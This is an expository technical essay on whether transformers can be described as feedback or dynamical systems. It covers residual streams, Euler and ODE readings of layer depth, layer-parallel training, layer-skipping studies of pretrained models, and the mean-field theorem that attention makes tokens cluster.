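# What feedback-circuit and dynamical-systems accounts of transformers explain and what they miss

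## What a transformer computes and what counts as feedback

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the standard design, activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) pass through each layer once, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next word. No connection runs from a later layer back to an earlier one. Researchers nevertheless describe transformers with differential equations and other mathematics built for systems that change over time, such as particles that attract each other, memories that settle into a stored pattern, and amplifiers with a feedback loop. These descriptions are exact for a few models, approximate for most, and sometimes little more than analogies. To tell these cases apart, we need to know precisely what the network computes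 and define feedback narrowly enough to exclude some computations.

### One forward pass

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most models since, takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. One run of this calculation is called a forward pass.

The pass starts with a lookup table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The list is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. To represent word order, older models added a second vector that encodes position. Most current models encode position later, inside the attention calculation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

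From here on each position in the text keeps one vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. If h(l) stands for the vectors that enter layer l, one for each position, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

where f_l is whatever layer l computes. The subscript on f is easy to skip over and turns out to matter a great deal. Each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so f_1 and f_2 are different functions. GPT-3 has 96 of them.

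Inside a layer, f_l has two parts. One is the attention sublayer, which moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with each position's key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream. A causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so the fifth token can draw only on tokens one to five.

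The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a vector with more entries, typically four times as many, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original number of entries and adds the output to the stream.

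In the common "pre-norm" arrangement, a normalization step rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before each sublayer uses it. Papers that study the inside of models tend to leave this step out of their equations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual justification in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*: for a fixed input, normalization comes close to a linear map times one scaling number, and the linear map can merge into the neighbouring weights. But the scaling number depends on the input, so disturbing the stream changes it, and every later sublayer then responds a little differently to everything else in the stream.

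The model normalizes the last layer's output once more, then multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores into next-token probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). A sampling program uses the probabilities to draw one token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again.

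Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP sublayers. This lets researchers ask how much one component contributed to a prediction. But the terms of the sum are not independent, because each sublayer computes its output from the sum so far. Deleting layer 10's output from a 40-layer model removes one term and also changes the outputs of layers 11 to 40. These changes sometimes partly compensate for the deletion, an effect known as self-repair.

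Because of the additions and the mask, influence can travel only up the stack and forward along the text. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, call the architecture "purely feedforward" for this reason, and they describe an experiment by Lepori and colleagues that shows a drawback. In Google's Gemma 2 9B model, the vector for the ambiguous word "bank" mixed the river and money meanings in the lower layers and settled on the river meaning only high in the stack. The lower layers cannot use that result when they process later words, because it exists only higher up. Mozer and colleagues trace some contradictory answers to this, such as advice on footwear for the river bank followed by a claim that the bank very likely has a cash machine. They add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

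Training does send signals from the top of the stack to the bottom, since it uses the error in the final prediction to adjust weights throughout the stack. But these adjustments happen only between forward passes.

### What a feedback loop does

Engineers have a settled definition of feedback. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines it as a connection of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. An early example in the book is the governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and closes the throttle. This slows the engine, and the balls fall back. By this definition, a network of components has feedback if a component's output later affects that same component's input. In a feedforward network, influence runs only from earlier components to later ones.

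An amplifier shows why the difference matters, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* works through the algebra. The amplifier multiplies whatever it receives by A. A second element takes a fraction B of the output, and the circuit subtracts that from the incoming signal before the amplifier receives it. With incoming signal x and output y, the amplifier receives x − By. So y = A(x − By), and solving for y gives the gain of the whole loop:

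y/x = A/(1 + AB)

If B = 0.1 and A = 1000, the gain is 1000/101, or 9.90. If the amplifier wears out and A falls to 500, the gain becomes 500/51, or 9.80. Halving A reduces the output by only about one percent because the circuit corrects for the loss. When the output drops slightly, the circuit subtracts less from the incoming signal, so the amplifier's input nearly doubles. For an incoming signal of 1 volt, that input rises from 0.0099 to 0.0196 volts.

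A circuit without a loop can have the same gain. For example, an amplifier with a gain of 1000 followed by a fixed attenuator that divides by 101 also has an overall gain of 9.90. While both circuits are intact, measuring their inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Halving the amplifier's gain makes the difference obvious, because the gain of the circuit without a loop drops to 4.95. This is why much of the evidence about feedback-like behaviour in transformers comes from experiments that deliberately damage a component (ablation). But recovery after damage does not prove that a loop exists, because a later component whose response depends on the damaged one could produce a similar recovery with influence running only forward.

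The loop does not remove noise that arrives with the signal. Nor does it protect against changes in B, so halving B in the example raises the gain from 9.90 to 19.6. It stops helping once the amplifier saturates, or reaches its maximum output. It also greatly reduces the gain, since this circuit needs an amplifier with a gain of 1000 to deliver a gain of about 10. If signals take time to travel round the loop, a high gain can also make the circuit overcorrect repeatedly, until its output oscillates or grows uncontrollably.

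### States, fixed points and disturbances

A simpler loop can introduce the remaining vocabulary. It starts with a number x and repeatedly replaces it with x + 0.5(10 − x). Each step halves the distance to 10. Starting from 0, the next values are 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and so on.

This is a dynamical system, which is a state and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. The state here is a single number; for a transformer it would be the full set of residual-stream vectors. The number 10 is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, which *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An attractor may be a single point, a ring or surface of points, or a cycle that the system repeats.

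Real systems are noisy and nobody can write down the full rule that governs them, so Khona and Fiete list practical signs of an attractor: the system's states gather in a small part of the space available to them, return there after a push, and stay there for a long time if left alone. The last sign is hard to apply to a transformer because its forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers.

The Jacobian describes how a small change in a step's input changes its output. For the loop above, it is the number 0.5, so an error of 1 becomes 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. When the input and output are vectors, the Jacobian is a matrix, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is the spectral radius. If the same Jacobian applies at every step and its spectral radius is below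 1, every disturbance eventually dies out.

A disturbance that eventually dies out can grow first. Consider a step P that turns a small change (a, b) into (2b, 0). Both eigenvalues of P are zero, and any disturbance is gone after two steps. Yet the disturbance (0, 1) doubles in size to (2, 0) after the first step. Matrices like P, without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal. In a process that runs for only a few dozen steps, this temporary growth may matter more than the eventual decay.

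Neuroscientists use these ideas to understand recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* is a typical example. It treats its networks as too high-dimensional and nonlinear to understand directly, and instead looks for points where the network's state nearly stops changing, because a simple linear system approximates the network near such points. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* uses the same method, searching numerically for fixed points and then computing the eigenvalues of the step-to-step Jacobian at each one.

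### Unrolling a loop into layers

Three stacked layers can reproduce three steps of the loop that approaches 10. Each layer computes f(x) = 0.5(10 − x) and adds the result to its input. Given an input of 0, the layers output 5, 7.5 and 8.75, the same numbers the loop produced. This is called unrolling, and it replaces the loop with one copy of the component for each pass, so every connection runs forward. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be unrolled.

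The residual update makes the correspondence especially close. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) studied residual networks for images, which add each layer's output to a running total just as transformers do. They showed that such a network is formally identical to a feedback system if all its layers share the same weights, which is also called weight tying. When trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, networks with tied weights kept most of the accuracy of the untied versions with far fewer parameters. From this they conjectured that very deep networks work well because they imitate recurrent computation.

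The experiment shows that a network trained with tied weights can do nearly as well on one image task. This falls short of the conjecture because it doesn't show that the layers of an ordinary network, trained without that constraint, come to resemble each other. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte make the general point that a deep feedforward network can be rewritten as a loop only if it is useful to apply the same function repeatedly.

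An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it does not apply a single rule repeatedly. If the targets in the three-layer example change from 10, 10, 10 to 10, 4, 20, the layers output 5, 4.5 and 12.25, starting from 0. This sequence has no limit to approach, because the first three layers do not determine what a fourth would do. There is also no single rule that could have a fixed point. In dynamical-systems terms, the stack is non-autonomous, meaning that its rule changes from step to step.

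Stability also becomes harder to judge. The step P from above wipes out any disturbance when applied twice. So does a second step, Q, which turns a change (a, b) into (0, 2a). But alternating the two, starting with Q, turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so this change grows fourfold with every pair of layers. Both steps have a spectral radius of zero, so finding a small spectral radius at every layer of a trained transformer doesn't show that the stack as a whole damps disturbances.

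Even if all its layers are identical, a network of fixed depth corrects late errors less than early ones because fewer layers remain to shrink them. In the three-layer network with a target of 10, an error of 2 added to the input shrinks to 0.25 by the output. The same error shrinks only to 1 if it is added after the second layer, and stays at 2 if it is added after the third. A loop that kept running would have removed all three errors.

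### Where a language model could have feedback

Feedback could occur in a language model between layers within one pass, through layers the model applies repeatedly, or through the text it generates.

A standard transformer has no feedback between its layers. Barez and colleagues treat the forward pass as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. The "circuits" that interpretability researchers extract are pieces of that graph, so they contain no loops. Ye, Hu and colleagues write in *Write Back the Δ* (2026) that what later layers add "cannot return to condition earlier processing". To test the effect of adding feedback, they took the residual stream at layer 18 of Google's Gemma 3 4B and wrote it back into layer 9, without changing the model's weights. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, fell from 23.7 to 22.8,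 and to 21.9 when they wrote back only the difference between the two layers. Writing layer 9's own state back into layer 9 made the predictions slightly worse, so the benefit came from what the layers in between had computed, which the lower layers could evidently use but normally never receive.

The word "standard" needs some care because designers keep changing the wiring. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes recent models that replace the plain addition with a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. These models are still feedforward because each layer takes input only from below it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets a layer take in the outputs of deeper layers from the previous token, which is feedback in the full sense.

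Repeated layers are the clearest case of feedback. A looped transformer applies the same block several times before it produces a token, and each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input. Because the weights are the same on every pass, the block repeats a single update rule, and questions about fixed points and spectral radius regain their ordinary meaning.

Every language model has a feedback loop when it generates text, even if it has no repeated layers, because each token it outputs becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. Mozer and colleagues describe written-out "thinking" as a way around the depth limit because the model turns a result from deep in the stack into words, which every layer can then use. However, each pass through this loop carries little information, since a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to one token from the vocabulary.

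### What a dynamical account has to show

A standard pass contains no loop, but researchers still apply dynamical tools to it, partly because of the form of its equation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) traces this approach to the resemblance between h + f(h) and the standard way of computing a moving object's path in small steps, which suggests treating depth as time and the stream as a trajectory. Researchers also borrowed from physics a way to model many interacting things at once, with each token as a particle that moves under the influence of the others. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) attributes the popularity of that picture to its "explainability and rich behavior."

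Khona and Fiete call attractor models one of the biggest successes of neuroscience, because the models made specific predictions about the joint activity of many neurons that later recordings confirmed. Interpretability researchers would like something similar. The circuit approach tends to explain how a model produced one particular token, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is laborious in large models and often misses some of the pathways involved. A few quantities that summarise all the layers would, if they were the right ones, be a useful complement to it.

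Whether they are depends on three questions, and an account can do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether its assumptions hold in trained models. The particle picture, for instance, has mostly left out the MLP, and *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* identified only two earlier works that included it in the equations. A theorem about attention alone may be correct but have little bearing on a model with an MLP in every layer.

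Correctly predicting new measurements supports a dynamical-systems account much more strongly than fitting a curve to activations already recorded. For example, if a model's layers pull its activations towards an attractor, a disturbance injected at a middle layer should shrink by the final layer. Anyone with access to the weights can test this.

An account may correctly describe how fast the stream moves through the layers on average without explaining a particular output. If a model answers "Lyon" when the right answer is "Paris", for example, the stream may move in much the same way as it does when the model answers correctly. Some researchers who study trajectories have encountered this problem. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) notes that earlier measurements of velocity and acceleration capture how much and how fast the activations change, and fits a separate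 linear model for each topic to recover the directions of change. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* uses motion from layer to layer as one of its signals of faulty reasoning, but finds that motion alone is not enough to identify what the model computed.

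## Treating layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes. Most such equations have no solution that anyone can write down, so computers solve them in small steps. For dx/dt = F(x, t), where x is the state and t is time, the simplest procedure is Euler's method. It works out the current rate of change, assumes that this rate holds for a short time Δt, and moves the state accordingly:

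x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · F(x(t), t)

If Δt = 1, the right-hand side is x + F(x, t), which has the same form as the residual update h(l) + f_l(h(l)). The layer number represents time, the residual stream is the state, and F at time l is the function f_l that layer l computes. F depends on t because each layer has its own weights. The mathematician Weinan E proposed this interpretation for residual image networks in 2017.

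Any stack of residual layers can be written in this notation, even one with random weights, so the notation alone predicts nothing. Treating the layers as steps of a differential equation is informative only if the solution of some continuous equation (a flow) stays close to the states the network passes through.

A transformer layer updates the stream twice, once with attention and once with the MLP. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, gave each kind of update its own term. If x_i is the vector at position i, their equation is

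dx_i/dt = F(x_i, [x_1, …, x_n], t) + G(x_i, t)

F is attention, which moves each token under the influence of the others, and G is the MLP, which moves each token on its own. Physicists solve equations of this kind by splitting them. In the simplest scheme, Lie–Trotter splitting, they take a step using F alone and then, from the result, a step using G alone. A transformer layer does the same by applying attention and then the MLP.

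A more accurate scheme, Strang–Marchuk splitting, takes half a step with G, a full step with F and another half step with G. Lu and colleagues built the Macaron Net, a transformer that follows this pattern by placing an MLP on each side of the attention sublayer. It did better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters on every task they tried. *IIET* (2025) similarly replaces the Euler step with an implicit, iterative one because Euler's method has large errors.

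The Macaron result supports the differential-equation reading less than it may seem to. The theorem behind it is about how closely a scheme follows a given equation, but a language model is trained only to predict text, with no such equation specified. The theorem also covers only the error from splitting. If the MLPs output zero, a Macaron layer is a single Euler step, no more accurate than any other. The new arrangement may well help for reasons unrelated to differential equations.

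### When a network stays close to a flow

Euler's method treats the rate of change as constant during each step. This is inaccurate if the state moves far enough that F has a different value at the new position, or if F itself changes with time. For a transformer's layers to approximate a differential equation, their updates therefore have to be small and their weights have to change slowly with depth.

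Large updates can do things that no flow can. A layer that adds f(x) = −2x to its input x turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. A flow along a line can't make this swap, because the two states would have to meet on the way and would follow the same path from then on. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) trained a 300-layer residual network whose paths do cross.

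They also worked out how far a network can stray from a flow. In their version each of N layers adds 1/N times its output, so the whole stack covers one unit of time. The distance between the network's state and the flow is at most

C(e^L − 1) / (2NL)

where L limits how strongly a layer's output responds to changes in its input, and C is the largest acceleration along the path. The N in the denominator suggests that a deep enough network must be close to a flow. But if neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, F has to change by that amount within a time of 1/N, so C grows in proportion to N and cancels the benefit.

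One of their examples has a single weight per layer, which alternates between 1 and −1. Each of the N layers adds the square of its weight divided by N, so a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. If the differential equation interpolates linearly between the weights, the weight passes through zero between each pair of layers. Its square then averages 1/3, so the flow ends at 1/3 however many layers the network has. Interpolating between the layers' outputs instead gives exactly 1. A network therefore doesn't determine a single equation, and whether it follows "its" flow depends on how we interpolate between layers.

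Sander and colleagues found a case where training preserves smoothness across layers. If the layers are linear, neighbouring layers start out nearly identical, and the initial loss is small, then gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers close and the network approaches a flow as depth increases. This result doesn't cover transformers, which are not linear and normally start with independent random weights in every layer.

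Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, do not require neighbouring layers to have similar weights. They hold the equation's weights constant within each layer and let them jump at the boundaries. If each layer adds ε times its output, and the total time (ε times the number of layers) is fixed, the network's state stays within a constant times ε of the equation's solution at every depth. The proof assumes that layer outputs are bounded, that changing a layer's input changes its output by at most L times as much for some fixed L, and that the states stay in a bounded region. The layer they analyse in detail has one attention head and no normalization, but the argument covers any layer that meets the assumptions.

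The constant in the error bound can be very large. In the proof, each step adds a new error of order ε², and each later layer can multiply the existing error by up to 1 + εL. A standard transformer has ε = 1. If L is also 1, then 32 layers can multiply an early error by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Setting ε to 1/32 doesn't help, because F and L must then both be 32 times as large to describe the same network. The theorem is informative about very deep networks with very small updates, but for an existing model we have to measure the error.

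### Subdividing the steps

A numerical method should get closer to the exact answer as its steps shrink. For dx/dt = −x with x = 1 at time 0, the exact value at time 3 is 0.050. Euler's method gives 0 with a step of 1, 0.016 with a step of 0.5 and 0.042 with a step of 0.1.

A network that approximates a flow should pass the same refinement test. If we halve the step size by applying each layer twice with the same weights and adding half its output each time, the prediction should hardly change.

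It is easy to build a network that fails. Suppose the training data come from the process above, sampled once per unit of time. Over that interval x shrinks to 0.368 of its value, so a residual layer that fits the data perfectly computes f(x) = −0.632x. Three such layers give exactly the right answer. But f is the average change over a whole interval, while the equation needs the rate of change at each instant, so smaller steps make the answer worse:

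| Step size | Euler's method with the true rate, −x | Residual layer fitted at step 1, −0.632x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.141 |

Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in networks trained on a swinging pendulum. They put a small network inside one step of Euler's method and trained it to predict the pendulum's next position and speed. At the sampling interval of the training data, the network was far more accurate than would be expected of Euler's method. When they halved the step, its predictions drifted away from the true motion. They also trained networks inside more elaborate schemes, including the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which evaluates F four times per step and combines the results. These networks stayed accurate at the smaller step.

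They repeated the test on image classifiers. A network with Euler steps, equivalent to an ordinary residual network, scored 93.8 percent on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell sharply when they changed the number of steps even slightly. A version trained with RK4 scored 93.6 percent. Without retraining, it still scored 93.4 percent when they cut each of its three blocks from 32 steps to 11 (using a variant of RK4), and 92.3 percent with 6 steps. The two networks were about equally accurate with their original step counts, so high accuracy is no evidence that a network approximates a flow.

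A flow can run backwards, so if a residual network approximates one, subtracting a layer's update from its output should recover its input. Sander and colleagues tried using this to save memory during training. It failed when they trained ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer image network, on the large ImageNet dataset, but it worked for much deeper networks. It also worked when they trained a network with tied weights, copied those weights into a deeper network and then let the weights differ between layers. This procedure raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1 to 75.1 percent. Residual networks can evidently be brought close to a flow, but ordinary training at ordinary depths does not reliably do so.

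Early attempts to build a transformer as a continuous flow went badly. Baier-Reinio and De Sterck (2020), in *N-ODE Transformer*, let an equation solver choose how many steps to take for each input. They hoped the extra steps would help with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. With vectors of eight or more numbers, ordinary transformers averaged over 98 percent accuracy on strings of up to six bits, while the continuous ones never reached 90 percent and took several times as long to train. The solver adds steps when the path is hard to compute accurately, and a harder question does not necessarily make the path harder to compute. More recent designs have done better, including one in *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) that is competitive with GPT-large on a range of language benchmarks.

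These models were designed to be continuous. Queiruga and colleagues ran the refinement test on a pendulum and on image classifiers, and the result could differ for an ordinary pretrained language model. The nearest evidence for transformers comes from training methods that replace a network with a coarser copy of itself.

### Training with a coarser network

Layers normally run one after another, so a GPU that holds the upper half of a network has to wait for the one that holds the lower half. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (Jiang, Cyr and colleagues, 2026) reduces the waiting with a technique from physics simulation. The method starts with guesses of the residual stream at several depths, so that every GPU can run its own layers at once. The guesses are wrong at first, so the output of one GPU's layers doesn't match the guess that the next GPU started from. A coarse network,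 which keeps only every second or fourth layer and takes correspondingly longer steps, then carries corrections through the stack. The same procedure works for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Enough repetitions would give the exact result, but the method is only fast if one or two are sufficient. That requires the coarse network to approximate the full one well, so the method works like a refinement test in reverse, with fewer, longer steps instead of more, shorter ones.

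The stand-in was good early in training and then got worse. Jiang and colleagues trained a 128-layer BERT (a text encoder), a 20-layer GPT-2 and a 32-layer image transformer. Each model's loss at first followed that of ordinary training, then diverged. Repetitions stopped reducing the remaining mismatch after about 70,000 batches for BERT, 6,000 for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the image model. Switching to exact training at that point brought the loss back to its normal course. This suggests that training moves the layers away from what a coarser network can approximate, although for GPT-2 and the image model the evidence comes only from the backward pass.

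In GPT-2, the layers' sensitivity to changes in their input rose first in the last few layers and then in the very first ones, and it stayed low for longer in the middle. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed two layers at each end exactly, used the parallel method for the 16 in between, and scaled down the outputs of those 16 by a factor of 16. These changes kept the parallel run much closer to ordinary training.

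In *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) split a 12-layer language model into two coarse 6-layer copies, one with the odd layers and one with the even, and trained these for part of the early phase. The full model reached the same loss with 44 percent less computation. They moved each untrained layer's weights a quarter of the way towards those of its trained neighbour. Copying the weights outright would be the natural step if neighbouring layers were samples of one smooth function, but Lauga and colleagues judged that this would lose too much information in a network of only 12 layers.

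These methods save time even if the finished model does not resemble a flow, because the approximation has to hold only roughly, and only while training is far from done.

### What pretrained models do with their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied trained models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but also Alibaba's Qwen 3 series. They mostly used maths problems because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms performance most on maths.

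In the first half of Llama, each layer adds a vector whose length is a fairly steady fraction of the stream's. Near the middle this fraction drops sharply, especially for attention, and it rises again only in the last few layers. So the upper half, apart from its very end, comes closer to meeting the small-update condition. The stream's growth could explain part of the drop. Each layer adds to the stream, but normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size. Later outputs therefore tend to be small relative to the stream unless the weights grow to compensate, and most training recipes penalise large weights.

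Small updates are also weak evidence that neighbouring layers do similar things. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that generate text by filling in masked words over many passes, the stream points in nearly the same direction before and after a middle layer. But if a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the two states is still 0.995. The next layer could add an unrelated vector and the similarity could be just as high.

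Skipping layers is more informative. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Removing a first-half layer changed them a lot, much more than removing a second-half layer did. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the first-half layers for the model's next-token prediction. The researchers also skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a second-half layer this way made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. When they converted the stream at each depth directly into a prediction, that prediction began to approach the final answer at about the same depth where these other changes occurred. They concluded that the upper layers mostly adjust the probabilities for the current token, largely independently of each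 other.

Many small adjustments to a prediction resemble the steps of a flow, but the layers' independence fits that reading poorly, because each step in a dynamical system depends on the state that the previous steps produced. If the upper layers barely respond to one another, they could run side by side and have their outputs added up, with much the same result. Treating depth as time is then harmless but explains very little. An earlier finding by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, that models tolerate swapping neighbouring layers except at the two ends, is ambiguous in the same way. Swapping two neighbours could have little effect because the steps are small or because neither layer uses the other's output.

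The first half looks more like a series of distinct operations. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream. The first layer's output is roughly at right angles to the stream, which they interpret as a sign that the layer mostly gathers context from nearby tokens. The next few layers strengthen the stream's existing content. The rest of the first half tends to cancel parts of it, and at the middle the model switches abruptly back to strengthening it. They also found pairs of layers, often far apart, in which the later layer builds directly on the earlier one's output. The abrupt switch is hard to reconcile with weights that change slowly with depth, although a smooth flow could include phases of growth and cancellation.

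Their best evidence for a flow comes from comparing two models of different depths. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at about the same relative depth, such as a third of the way up each model. We would expect this if both models followed the same path and the deeper one took smaller steps, but also if both went through the same sequence of distinct stages, with each stage taking up the same share of the layers in both models.

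Harder problems did not make the models rely more on later layers, either. Csordás and colleagues computed the average depth at which layers influenced later tokens, and found that it stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a maths benchmark and across questions that needed different numbers of reasoning steps. A solver with a fixed number of steps would behave this way, but any other fixed stack of layers would too.

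Applying each layer twice at half strength could separate some of these possibilities. If the middle and upper layers of a pretrained model take small steps along a flow, splitting them this way should leave its predictions almost unchanged. Splitting the first layer or the last few, which Jiang and colleagues had to compute exactly, should change the predictions more. If splitting the middle layers changes them just as much, those layers are not small steps of a flow, even if the streams before and after them look similar.

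## Treating tokens as particles that attract one another

Mathematicians have studied how attention makes tokens influence one another by reducing the transformer to attention and normalization. In this simplified model, tokens are particles that attract each other on the surface of a sphere. The central theorem is that they nearly always converge to a single point.

A transformer whose token vectors kept converging would gradually lose the differences between its tokens from layer to layer. If all the vectors became exactly equal, no later layer could separate them, because an MLP gives equal outputs for equal inputs and attention would average identical values. Trained models predict different next words at different positions, so their vectors don't collapse completely. Either something missing from the particle model prevents the collapse, or the collapse is too slow to matter at the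 depths people use.

### Attention on a sphere

The model comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. Each of the n tokens is a vector x_i of length 1, which moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i( w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n )

w_ij = e^(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k e^(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩)

Tokens have length 1, so the dot product ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the cosine of the angle between two of them. The w_ij are ordinary softmax attention weights, and β sets how selective they are. At β = 0 every token attends equally to all tokens, and at a large β it attends almost entirely to itself and its closest neighbours. P_i stands in for normalization by removing the part of the average that points along x_i, so the token turns without changing length.

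When two tokens are 60 degrees apart and β = 1, each gives the other a weight of 0.38 and turns towards it at about 19 degrees per unit of time. At β = 9, the weight is 0.011 and each token turns at about half a degree per unit of time.

The equation contains no query, key or value matrices because the model sets all three to the identity at every layer. The model has a single attention head and no MLP. It also has no causal mask, so every token attracts every other. It treats depth as continuous time, although Geshkovski and colleagues say that the same techniques give the same results for separate layers. The model also omits the learned scale factors from normalization. To support this simplification, they cite ALBERT, a text encoder in which these factors are nearly constant, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008. In their simulations, clusters also formed when the query,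 key and value matrices were random.

### Synchronizing oscillators

If the tokens have only two dimensions, they move on a circle and an angle θ_i describes each one. A variant of the model that is easier to analyse divides by n instead of the softmax denominator. On the circle it becomes

dθ_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j e^(β cos(θ_i − θ_j)) sin(θ_i − θ_j)

At β = 0 the exponential equals 1, and the equations reduce to the Kuramoto model, the standard description of how coupled oscillators synchronize. This model has feedback in the full sense, because each oscillator pulls on the others and their movement then changes how they pull on it.

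Tokens in a transformer interact more weakly than particles that attract one another. Token A's vector at layer 5 can affect token B's at layer 6, which can affect token A's at layer 7, so influence returns to a token only at a later layer. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask prevents even this, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

The variant also has an energy function, which is the sum of e^(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) over all pairs of tokens (including each token with itself), divided by 2βn². The tokens always move so as to increase it. For two tokens at β = 1, the energy is 0.77 if they point in opposite directions, 0.93 if they are at right angles and 1.36 if they coincide. Rigollet (2026) explains in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, an overview of this research, that tokens in the softmax version climb the same function, but with a different rule for measuring steepness.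 Such a function exists only if the weight matrices satisfy a symmetry condition, which identity matrices do.

### Why nearly every start ends in one cluster

The theorem applies to two or more tokens in at least three dimensions, with any β of zero or more. Under these conditions, the distance between every pair of tokens goes to zero from almost every starting arrangement, meaning that a random start has zero probability of being an exception. Rigollet sketches the proof, which grew out of work on synchronization on spheres.

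The energy can only rise, and it is smooth enough that the tokens must settle into some resting state. There are many resting states. For instance, two tokens at opposite poles stay where they are because each pulls the other straight through the sphere, with no pull along the surface. But if we nudge one slightly, some of the pull acts along the surface and the tokens meet. Every resting state except the single cluster has some direction in which a small nudge makes the tokens leave it. The starting arrangements that lead to these unstable states form a set of lower dimension, like a line drawn on a surface, so a random start misses them.

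The proof sets no limit on how long the collapse takes. But if all the tokens start in the same hemisphere, they approach the common point exponentially fast. Random tokens meet this condition whenever their vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Many current models accept texts with far more tokens than their vectors have dimensions, so the exponential rate doesn't automatically apply to those texts.

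To model very long texts, researchers often replace individual tokens with a continuous density. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that this density also shrinks to a point exponentially fast if β is small enough and the starting density is not perfectly balanced around the sphere. But for β of 100 or more, they constructed a resting state with more than one cluster, so a large β can keep a continuum of tokens in separate clusters indefinitely, even though any finite number of tokens would almost surely merge.

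The theorem also depends on the weights. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) allows more general query, key and value matrices. If the value matrix is a rotation, the tokens can circle the sphere without ever reaching a fixed point.

### Groups that last

When β is large, the tokens spend most of their time in several separate groups. Suppose the cosine between two tight groups is c. A token then gives each member of the other group e^(−β(1−c)) times the weight it gives a member of its own. For c = 0.5, this factor is 0.0067 at β = 10 and 0.000045 at β = 20. Raising β from 10 to 20 therefore makes these groups merge about 150 times more slowly.

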